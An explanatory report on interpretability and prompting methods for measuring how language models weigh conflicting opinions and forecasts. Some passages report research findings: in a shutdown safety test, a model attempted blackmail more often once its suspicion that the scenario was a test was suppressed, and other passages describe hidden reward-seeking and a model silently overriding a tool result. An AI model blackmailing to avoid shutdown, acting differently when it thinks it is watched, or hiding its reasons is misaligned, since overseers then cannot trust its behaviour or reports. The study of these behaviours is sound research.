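A word read from a model's activations could be a by-product that the model never uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by editing the activations, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens gives every token a direction, a pattern of activation that raises that token's score. The researchers swapped the amounts of two such directions and left everything else unchanged.

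The researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal activity, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step. The answer matched the new step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The same directions affected what the model reported. When Sonnet was told to think of a sport and then name it, its answer was soccer. Replacing the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction changed the answer to rugby.

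Gurnee and colleagues define an activation's J-space component as the part that a small number of J-lens directions can rebuild. When they recorded Sonnet's full pattern for a concept by another method, this component accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. They then swapped the J-space component and the rest of the pattern separately, and did the same for the unstated steps in reasoning problems.

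| Part swapped | New concept among the five likeliest reports | Answer changed to match the new reasoning step |
|---|---|---|
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space component held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that even the small effect of the other part came mostly from its influence on the J-space component in later layers.

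### Processing that doesn't depend on these words

Much of what a model does seems to bypass the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. It said French when asked to name the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. The word "Spanish" was readable in all of these tasks, including the ones in which the swap made no difference.

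The J-lens sometimes shows no word for something the model is tracking. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to keep track of how long each line is, but the J-lens showed no numbers while Sonnet did this. When Sonnet was asked how many characters the line had, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where Sonnet broke its lines.

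The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. With the heaviest suppression, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated step. It barely changed on multiple-choice questions from MMLU or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell much less when Sonnet wrote out its working than when it answered directly, which fits the argument that writing can replace steps a model would otherwise perform internally.

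### What this implies for weighing opinions

None of these experiments involved weighing opinions, so what follows is an inference. Suppose a model reads forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60%, and the J-lens shows "expert", "doubt" and "risk" just before the model answers. This would be good evidence that the model had these concepts available, but it would not show how much each forecast affected the answer.

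The list doesn't show how its words are related. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a list that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" but not the relationship between them. "Expert" and "doubt" could appear because the model doubts the expert or because the expert doubts that the catastrophe will happen, and these doubts would have opposite effects on the answer.

Scores don't provide the missing weights either. A high score for "expert" means that the activation strongly disposes the model to say "expert", not that the expert's forecast moved the estimate by ten percentage points.

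Numbers are another problem. One experiment tested whether a single swap could redirect several tasks. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across all 16 tasks, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength, and number words were among the least reliable. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or in a form that doesn't match the words for them. But when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. An explicit calculation may therefore be much easier to read than a rough judgment.

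It is also unclear whether weighing opinions would use the J-space. Turning three forecasts into "about 30%" might resemble answering a question with an unstated step, or it might resemble judging the tone of a text, which the model could still do after the suppression. Gurnee and colleagues have no way to predict which tasks need the J-space. In Kawada and Kellis's experiments, the J-lens missed the part of Llama's activations that determined whether the model adopted a proposed answer.

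The J-lens could still help to explain a weight measured in another way. Bajaj and Tiganj found that Llama 3.3 70B moved much further towards an answer from nine experts than towards the same answer from nine friends. An experimenter could leave "experts" in the prompt but replace "expert" with "friend" in the activations. If the answer then moved only as far as it does for friends, the label would be influencing the answer through the concept that the J-lens reads. The experimenter would still have to measure the size of that influence by comparing the model's answers.

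### What fits into the J-space

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can name only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack on AI systems, shows up as two separate words that the reader has to connect. A consideration such as "these experts have read the same papers" would be even harder to recognise. Gurnee and colleagues propose extensions for longer phrases, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same problem. Some of the token lists that the J-lens produces also make no sense to readers, and nobody knows whether these lists contain noise or concepts that people fail to recognise.

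The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness. In this theory, the brain does most of its processing in separate specialised systems, and a person becomes aware of information when it enters a workspace that all of these systems can use. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcome the findings but discuss several limits, some of which affect what a model could report about how it weighs opinions.

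Some researchers point out that human introspection works mainly for slow, step-by-step thought, and that people often invent explanations for the rest of their thinking. They suspect the same is true of Claude, which wrongly describes how it adds numbers, but they consider the evidence insufficient so far. If they are right, a model could correctly report that it considered an expert's credentials and still be wrong about how much the expert's forecast counted, because the weighing happened in a process it couldn't observe.

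The J-space may also hold less than it first appears to. About 25 J-lens directions are active at a time, but many stand for closely related words. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were still present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache therefore think the J-space holds one or two coherent ideas per layer. Twelve separate forecasts in a prompt would probably not fit, although the model could still use attention to look back at them.

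In the human brain, information seems to enter the workspace completely or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache objected that an early draft of the research had not shown this for Claude, so the researchers ran another experiment. They replaced a country's name in the input with a mixture of two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

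This could matter for weighing opinions because weights are a matter of degree. A model that gives one expert a weight of 0.4 and another 0.6 has to preserve both influences. If the J-space tends to settle on a single interpretation, it might contain only the final combined estimate, or not even that. This is speculative because identifying a country is very different from averaging forecasts, and because Dehaene and Naccache accept that the workspace's contents can vary in intensity.

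Researchers also want to know whether the J-space encodes confidence. It may register failure, since "damn" appeared there after the model was told to suppress a thought and failed. *U-Space* (2026) has since adapted the averaged Jacobian to read a model's uncertainty at different layers. Even a good reading would describe the model's overall uncertainty and would not show a user which of several conflicting forecasts had caused it.

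### Describing an activation in sentences

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models to describe activations in sentences, which can express relationships that a list of words can't. Both models in a pair start as copies of the model being studied. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

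If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, training reduces

error = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

which is the squared distance between them. The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the error divided by the variance of the activations. It is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly.

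This formula does not require readable English, and some early versions produced garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, raising the explained share to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training on the error then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

To test whether the descriptions matched something the model used, the researchers edited them. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, changed related words to match, and had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to Opus's activations made "mouse" and "house" the most common rhymes. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

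A second test showed that such edits do more than make the model say the words they contain. The user asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt specified a reward for even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, Opus gave odd numbers more often than when they steered in a random direction. But the original behaviour was fragile and doesn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

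In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and had gone back to that answer. An attribution graph supported this, but also showed that the tool's result had some influence, though less than the earlier answer. This evidence is unusually close to an internal account of weighing, but it covers only one prompt with a known right answer and gives no numerical weights.

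### Why a good reconstruction can contain false claims

Training checks only the rebuilt activation, not whether the sentences are true. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer wrote that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage didn't mention. A false detail like this may do the reconstruction little harm, or even improve it, because it points the reconstructor towards the right subject.

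Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were true more often when they described general themes rather than specifics, and when they were repeated at neighbouring positions. Removing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

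Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the problem more directly on one publicly available pair, using the pair's own reconstructor to test which of two descriptions better matched an activation. The verbalizer's description matched better than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It matched better than versions of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

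A claim about how much weight the model gave each opinion would be hard to check this way. "The model relied mostly on the second expert" and "the model relied mostly on the third expert" differ in one detail and would probably lead to very similar reconstructions. Denamganaï tested only claims that could be checked against the conversation, which should be easier to verify than claims about the model's own processing.

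A description that accounts for 70% of the variance could also miss how much each opinion counted, because that information could be in the other 30%. A small part of an activation can have a large effect, as the J-space component shows.

Newer versions may be more reliable. The original method judges a description by the single activation that the reconstructor produces from it. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead models the whole range of activations that would fit the description. False claims did grow during training in its experiments, but this change limited the growth and kept the descriptions useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also reports fewer false claims, and lets the verbalizer use several layers and positions at once. Its tests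 include whether a description reveals that a hint misled the model, which is closer to the influence of an opinion. Results on every test improved early in training, but longer training made some of them worse.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users of these tools still rely mainly on the reconstruction score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this score is the wrong test of faithfulness, because a description is faithful only if the activation plays the role the description gives it. Testing this requires changing the activation and seeing how the model responds.

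### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

Any method that only reads activations can show what information they contain without showing how the model uses it. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe that predicts the average of three forecasts almost perfectly from a model's activations. This wouldn't show that the model had averaged the forecasts, because the activations might contain only the three separate numbers, and the probe could be doing the averaging. With the forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60%, the probe would output 28.3% even if the model ignored the first forecast and gave the others weights of 0.75 and 0.25, because the researcher trained the probe to predict an equally weighted average.

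The researcher could learn more by intervening, for example by raising the supposed average in the activations while leaving the three separate forecasts as they were. If the model's answer rose accordingly, and a random change of the same size had no such effect, the model would probably be using the average. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have another copy of the average or might not represent it in the direction the researcher changed. Large changes can also put a model into states it would never reach on its own.

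Interventions can also measure the influence of a consideration that the prompt doesn't contain. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. In 71% of runs it said the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its suspicion therefore made some difference, but in most runs it declined for other reasons.

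The same method could show whether a concept such as "extinction" affects a model's estimate of the danger from AI, even when the user hasn't mentioned extinction. It would be less suited to measuring how much Yudkowsky's writings influence the estimate, because suppressing his name would not remove what the model had learned from them.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from the inside

In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues tried to use J-lens readings to recognise unfaithful chains of thought in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They started with five collections of labelled reasoning texts. In one, every answer followed a misleading hint, and the text counted as faithful if it acknowledged this. In the other four, expert annotators had judged the reasoning.

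The researchers fed each text to Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B and measured, for each layer and each fifth of the text, how closely the model's activations matched certain words. They then trained a classifier on these measurements to tell faithful texts from unfaithful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of text, was 0.85 with Qwen and 0.88 with Llama in the collection with hints, and between 0.62 and 0.77 in the other four. Guessing would score 0.5. The average over all five collections was about 0.74 for each model, roughly 0.09 higher than the best alternative.

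But other models had written most of the texts. Ten models produced the collection with hints and four produced the rest, so the classifier's input was usually the activations of one model reading another model's reasoning. Those activations can't show the computation that led to the original answer. The classifier may have learned to recognise what unfaithful reasoning looks like to a reader. The words most closely associated with faithful texts in the hint collection included "text", "provided" and "assess", which would fit that explanation.

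The annotators' labels may also reflect plausibility more than faithfulness. Wang and colleagues didn't change the activations to test whether the patterns they found affected any answer. A classifier like this could help select suspicious texts to examine more closely, but a user couldn't learn from it which opinion the model had relied on.

### What a full account of one probability would need

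Suppose again that a model reads the three forecasts and writes "30%". A full account of its internal activity would identify the estimate it was inclined to give before reading the forecasts, how each forecast affected that estimate, and the steps that led it to write "30%".

| What the account would need | What present tools can supply |
|---|---|
| The model's initial leaning | Probes can predict some numerical answers before the model writes them, but not where they came from |
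| Each forecast, linked to its source | The J-lens can show the words, and descriptions can suggest the links but may be wrong |
| The influence of each forecast | Patching can measure how much of it passes through a chosen position and layer |
| The operation that combines them | Attribution graphs have revealed such operations for simple sums |
| The combined estimate, and proof that the model uses it | Swaps and patching have done this for intermediate steps with known answers |
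| Assurance that nothing important is missing | No present tool provides this |

Patching comes closest to giving a numerical weight. A researcher could run the prompt once with the middle forecast at 20% and once at 40%, then copy the activations at that forecast's position from the second run into the first. If this changed the answer as much as editing the prompt did, the copied activations would account for the forecast's full effect. Repeating the test at later positions and layers would show which activations carry that effect from there.

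The operation that combines the forecasts is harder to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their descriptions can't show how a model combines representations across layers or what algorithm it follows. Attribution graphs can show some of this, but not why the model attended more to one forecast than another.

A complete account, like any rule for weighing opinions, would also have to predict the model's answers to new combinations of forecasts. Even then, a circuit that combined forecasts about elections might play little part when the model estimates the danger from AI.

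## What can prompting establish?

Most users can't read a model's activations, but anyone can change a prompt and see whether the answer changes. When a model explains how it reached an answer, it is making a claim, and its answers to altered prompts are evidence that can support or refute that claim.

### Experiments on a model's answers

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that such experiments are a real method of discovery, and that researchers look down on this work because they confuse it with prompt engineering. Prompt engineers search for the wording that works best on a task and needn't understand why it works. Prompt science, as Holtzman and Tan call it, uses prompts to find and confirm regularities in a model's output, and its claims must be falsifiable.

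The best argument for this view is what researchers have already learned by prompting. They found that models solve mathematics problems better when told to think step by step, and developers later built this into the training of reasoning models. Another example is a 2024 study of shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Performance was good for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and far worse for others. This is good evidence, obtained without looking inside the model, that the skill depended on how often examples appeared in the training text.

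Prompting is less suited to finding the steps a model follows. Holtzman and Tan themselves give the example of small networks that had learned to add numbers on a circular scale, like the hours on a clock. When researchers took these networks apart, they found that some turned addition into rotation around a circle and others used a different method. Since both kinds could give the right sums, asking them for sums probably would not have told them apart.

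Holtzman and Tan also claim that language models are easier to study than people because they have no observer effects, meaning they don't behave differently when studied. This now looks wrong, since Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse in a safety test when they suppressed its suspicion that the scenario was fake.

Researchers can engage in "prompt hacking" by trying many wordings and reporting the one that gives the result they want. Holtzman and Tan reply that if a better prompt gets a better result, then the model with that prompt really is that capable. This is reasonable for a test of ability, but not for measuring how much weight a model gives an expert, because no prompt is best for that. An experimenter who chose the wording after seeing the results could report a very misleading weight, so it is important to fix the wordings in advance.

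### Measuring the weight of each opinion

Suppose a reader wants to know how a chat model weighs three experts' forecasts of a catastrophe. The reader describes the experts and their forecasts in a prompt and asks the model for one probability. The reader then writes many versions of the prompt, drawing each forecast at random from a list such as 5%, 20%, 50% and 60%. The three draws have to be independent, because if two experts' forecasts always rose together, the reader couldn't tell which one had changed the answer. Large changes in the forecasts work better than small ones, since a model that tends to give round numbers may answer 30% whether an expert says 20% or 25%.

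The reader also shuffles the order of the experts and swaps their names or descriptions while keeping the numbers in place. For example, the answers might average 36% when the prompt attributes a 60% forecast to a professor and a 5% forecast to a blogger, and 22% when the two descriptions are swapped. If the answer is a weighted sum of the forecasts, the professor's weight is higher than the blogger's by (36 − 22)/(60 − 5), or about 0.25.

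Each version goes into several fresh conversations, with any memory of earlier chats switched off, because a model that can see its previous answer tends to stick to it. A few prompts should contain no forecasts at all, to show what the model answers without them. A linear regression then finds the weights that best fit all the answers:

answer = *b* + *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + error,

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the forecasts and *b* is a constant. Further terms can measure the effect of coming first or last. The weights needn't add up to 1. If they add up to 0.7, the model may be giving the other 0.3 to its own initial leaning, which Kawada and Kellis's law describes for single proposed answers.

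Psychologists call this method policy capturing, and it grew out of research on judgment that goes back to Hammond's work in the 1950s. Researchers show a judge many cases whose features vary, fit weights to the judgments, and compare these captured weights with the ones the judge reports. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises the results as showing that people have real but partial insight into their own weights. It also warns that a poor match between the two sets of weights may mean that the judge lacks insight, judges inconsistently, or was thinking of a quality the researcher didn't measure. For instance, a model that reports giving an expert a lot of weight might be describing how seriously it took the expert's arguments rather than how far it moved towards the expert's number.

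When the right answers are known, the same analysis can show whether a judge relies on the right features. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied it to language models judging whether reviews were deceptive. After their later training, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail had almost no correlation with the truth (0.03). They ignored the most informative single feature, the use of words such as "I" and "my" (correlation −0.33). There are no known right answers for the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a regression can show which experts a model relies on but not which ones it should rely on.

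Fitted weights can be stable. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted them to language models that judge which of two texts is better, and found that estimates from separate halves of a model's judgments agreed closely, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99. The weights of different models correlated at only 0.61 on average. Researchers can also check whether the fitted weights predict new answers better than a simpler rule. In Freedman and Toni's experiments on choices between drugs, policies and software, a rule that weighted every attribute equally was 11% less accurate than the fitted weights.

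### A worked estimate

In a hypothetical example, a model is given forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60%, and its answers average 28%. This is almost exactly the simple average of the three forecasts, so one might conclude that the model weighed them equally.

The reader then raises the first expert's forecast from 5% to 50% and leaves everything else alone. The mean answer rises to 37%. The first expert's effective weight is therefore

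(37 − 28) / (50 − 5) = 0.2.

With equal weights, the answer would have risen to 43%. When the reader asks how much the first expert counted, the model replies about half. If that is right, the answer should have risen by 22.5 percentage points, to 50.5%.

The estimate of 0.2 is uncertain because answers vary between runs. Suppose answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two averages of *n* answers each is 8 × √(2/*n*), which gives the following 95% intervals.

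| Conversations per version | Interval for the effective weight |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.06 to 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

Five conversations would be just enough to reject the model's claim that the expert's weight is 0.5, but too few to show that the expert had any influence. Twenty would be enough to show some influence and to narrowly rule out equal weights, under which the expert's weight would be 0.33. A hundred would comfortably rule out equal weights. A regression uses the data more efficiently because every answer helps to estimate all three weights.

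A model's answers can vary enough between reruns to make a single answer unreliable. In Kauk's survey of estimates of existential risk, the reliability of a single answer was only 0.54, where 1 would mean that reruns made no difference. Averaging five answers raised the reliability to 0.85.

The weight also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the expert's forecast rose by 2.94 and the model's answer by 0.41, so the weight is 0.14 instead of 0.2. Both weights fit the same two averages, but they lead to different predictions. If the first expert said 0.5% instead of 5%, the answer would fall only to 27% with a weight of 0.2 on the probability scale, but to 22% with a weight of 0.14 in log-odds. The reader can run that prompt and see which prediction is closer. The weight of a half that the model reported is too high on both scales, since in log-odds it would have meant an answer of 63%.

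A single weight can also hide an interaction, where the effect of one opinion depends on the others. Changing the first expert's forecast might raise the answer by 14 points when the other two experts agree with each other and by 4 points when they don't. The average weight would still be 0.2, but the weight would be 0.31 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. A regression can detect this if it includes a term for whether the other two agree.

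Some interactions appear only because of the scale used to measure the model's answer. Suppose a model always gives the first expert a weight of 0.14 in log-odds. Raising that expert's forecast from 5% to 50% raises the model's answer by 9 percentage points if the answer starts at 28%, but by only 1.5 points if the other forecasts are so low that the answer starts at 3%. Someone who worked in percentage points would wrongly conclude that the model gave the expert almost no weight in the second case.

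### Recognising a reliable source and relying on it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, ran experiments of this kind on thirteen models with 500 fictional scenarios. In a typical scenario, two sources disagree about a fact, such as an object's location. One source has been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports, and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked the model in one conversation which source had the better record, and in another which answer it supported. They then swapped the records and measured how much the share of choices for each answer changed. They measured the effect of text order in a similar way.

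| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records (points) | Effect of changing the order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |

All six models could identify the more reliable source almost perfectly, but they differed in how much the record affected their choices. It determined GPT-6 Sol's choice every time and made no difference to Qwen3.8-27B's. Asking the models only which source was better would not have revealed this difference. The scenarios have no right answer, so they resemble contested questions more than most experiments do, although the models had to choose between two answers and didn't give probabilities.

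The effect of independent evidence also depended on the experimental set-up. In one set-up, two speakers gave the same answer, and the researchers varied whether both relied on one original record or each had a separate one. This changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points. In another set-up, which also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence, independence changed the model's choices by only 0.7 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results describe how a model responds to particular arrangements of evidence, not a single weight that holds in every context.

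How the prompt presents the evidence can change the weights too. Restating the track records and other relevant facts in Qwen3.5-27B's prompt raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4. Even irrelevant text of similar length reduced the effect of order from 41.8 to 16.0 points. Telling a model to weigh the experts by their records, or to explain its weights before it answers, may therefore change the weights the reader is trying to measure.

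### Wording, role and order in probability questions

The wording of a prompt can change the probability a model gives, even when the prompt contains no opinions. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 short prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions about events that the models couldn't have read about in training. A second test used longer prompts on the same questions and added two reasoning models. Its average forecast ranged from 38.4% to 50%, depending on the prompt. The lowest average came from a prompt that asked how often similar events had happened in the past, and the highest came from one written by superforecasters that asked for the odds under several conditions.

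Few of these changes made the forecasts more accurate. The superforecasters' prompt made them significantly worse, as did an instruction to use Bayesian reasoning. A short instruction to act as a superforecaster barely changed accuracy and left the average forecast at 45.3%, the same as with the plain question. But it moved individual forecasts further from 50%, increasing their average distance from 13.4 points to 17.1. An experimenter who looked only at the average forecast would have missed this change. The models are old, so the sizes of these effects may differ in current models.

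A test that one user posted on an internet forum shows how much a single word in a prompt can change a model's answer. The user asked GPT-4o for the probability that researchers would solve AI alignment before 2040, eight times for each of four audiences. The answers were similar for a researcher and a policymaker, but the probability was much higher when the prompt said the model was trying to reassure its audience. The test is only an illustration because it used one outdated model and few runs. It also isn't clear that the model did anything wrong, since the prompt had more or less asked for an optimistic answer.

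Prompt changes that shouldn't matter can also have large effects. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that seven models gave different advice depending on whether the prompt described identical probabilities as gains or as losses. The effect persisted when the researchers rewrote the prompts in a conversational style, and it was substantially larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. A reader with a question about AI could ask for the chance of a catastrophe in half the prompts and the chance of avoiding one in the other half.

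Wording can also distort the measurement of a weight. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how far models moved towards an answer that the prompt presented assertively. The shift was 42.5 percentage points with one style of prompt, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with a third. In a harder test with prompts in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, a paraphrase reduced how often Qwen3-8B chose the suggested answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. Running one prompt more times gives a more precise estimate for that prompt but can't reveal this kind of error. Kauk's survey has the same limitation because it used a single wording.

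Holtzman and Tan see this sensitivity to wording as an advantage for research because it lets experimenters find out what a model responds to. They are right that an effect of wording is a finding about the model. But it also means that anyone who wants to know how much weight a model gives an expert's opinion in general should test several wordings, report the weight for each, and treat the spread between them as part of the uncertainty.

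One forum user has proposed "opinion fuzzing", which means systematically putting a question to several models in many phrasings and with different simulated personas, then studying how the answers vary. The proposal's example uses 20 phrasings, 5 models and 4 personas, for a total of 400 short queries, at an estimated cost of $0.11 to $3.80 depending on the model. This is a sensible way to find unstable answers, but the spread of the answers doesn't show how uncertain the future is. The models learned from much of the same text, so they can agree and all be wrong, and a simulated sceptic may not think like a real one.

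### Checking a stated reason against new answers

A model's explanation often implies something about how it would have answered a slightly different question. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat agreement between the explanation and the model's actual answer to that question as a form of self-consistency. In their test, an experimenter changes a factor in the prompt that the model's reasoning described as decisive, then checks whether the new answer fits the reasoning. The same test works for reasons that a model gives after answering.

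| Stated reason | Change to the prompt | What should happen if the reason is true |
|---|---|---|
| The first expert counted for half | Raise the first forecast from 5% to 50% | The answer rises by about 22 points |
| The 60% forecast was an outlier and didn't count | Raise it to 90% | The answer stays the same |
| The professor counted most because of expertise | Swap the professor's description with the blogger's | The answer moves towards the forecast that now has the professor's name on it |
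| An arms race between nations adds to the risk | Add that the nations have signed a treaty that ends the race | The answer falls |

The altered question should go into a new conversation without the explanation. Otherwise the model might adjust its answer to fit what it has already written, and pass the test even if the explanation was wrong about the original answer.

An explanation that correctly predicts how the model responds to new prompts may still leave out other influences or misdescribe the steps the model took. A vague explanation, such as that the model considered a range of views, makes no prediction that prompting could test.

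An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. If the answer doesn't fall when the prompt says a treaty has ended the arms race, the arms race may have had no influence on it. But other reasons may have been enough to support the same number, or the model may not have treated the treaty as effective. Changing one factor can also change others, since people in a world with such a treaty would probably be more careful about AI in general. A numerical claim about a forecast in the prompt is much easier to test than a claim about the world, because the experimenter can change the number and nothing else.

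Pres and colleagues want developers to train models to pass such tests, and they consider Plunkett and colleagues' trained self-reports a step in that direction. They acknowledge that a model isn't necessarily honest just because its explanations match its behavior. A model could learn to look consistent when its input suggests that someone will check, and plausible-sounding explanations easily persuade people.

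Other consistency checks need no explanation from the model. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, as must the probabilities of any set of outcomes when exactly one of them has to happen. An event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecasting system that combined GPT-5.1 with a news search and answered each question separately. The average squared error was 0.047 for pairs of opposite events and 0.224 for larger sets of outcomes. If these are squared differences between the total and 1, the totals were typically off by about 22 and 47 percentage points.

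Averaging ten runs of each forecast reduced the errors on pairs and larger sets by only about 42%, so chance variation between runs didn't cause all of them. The researchers also trained a small model to reconcile all the related forecasts, using the written reasoning behind them. This reduced the inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and the forecasting error by 9.3%. Without the written reasoning, the forecasting error fell by only 2.7%. The reasoning therefore contained useful information about which forecasts to trust, even if it didn't fully explain how the system had produced them.

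These checks are attractive for questions like AI catastrophe because nobody has to wait for the outcome. Their results can also indicate accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) compared a range of forecasting systems and found that consistency on conditional probabilities correlated with accuracy at more than 0.9, though some other checks were barely informative. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question will always pass the test that the probabilities of opposite events add up to 100%. Passing also doesn't show how the model weighed anyone's opinion, since many different weightings would produce totals of 100%.

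### Other versions, suspected tests and absorbed opinions

*JudgeProfile* warns that its fitted weights describe a judge's behaviour, "not its internal computation". The same is true of the effective weights in the worked example, which predict what the model will write when the forecasts change within the range the reader tested.

The weights may also soon be out of date. Zhang and colleagues tested three successive Qwen models of the same size and found that changing the order of the text had an effect of 43.7 points in the first, 28.1 in the second and 8.2 in the third. A company can replace the model behind a chat service at any time, so anyone who reports a weight should record the exact model version and the date.

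A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Using a fresh conversation for each version of the prompt helps, because the model then has no evidence that the reader is varying the forecasts. But three unnamed experts with round numbers may still look artificial. The reader could put the same forecasts into a more natural text, such as a news article, and check whether the weights stay roughly the same.

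Prompting experiments cannot isolate the effect of opinions a model absorbed in training. The reader could include a forecast of 60% from an unnamed expert in the prompt, then attribute the same forecast to Yudkowsky. The difference between the two answers would show how his name changes the effect of a forecast in the prompt, but not how much his writings contribute to the answer the model gives without any forecasts.
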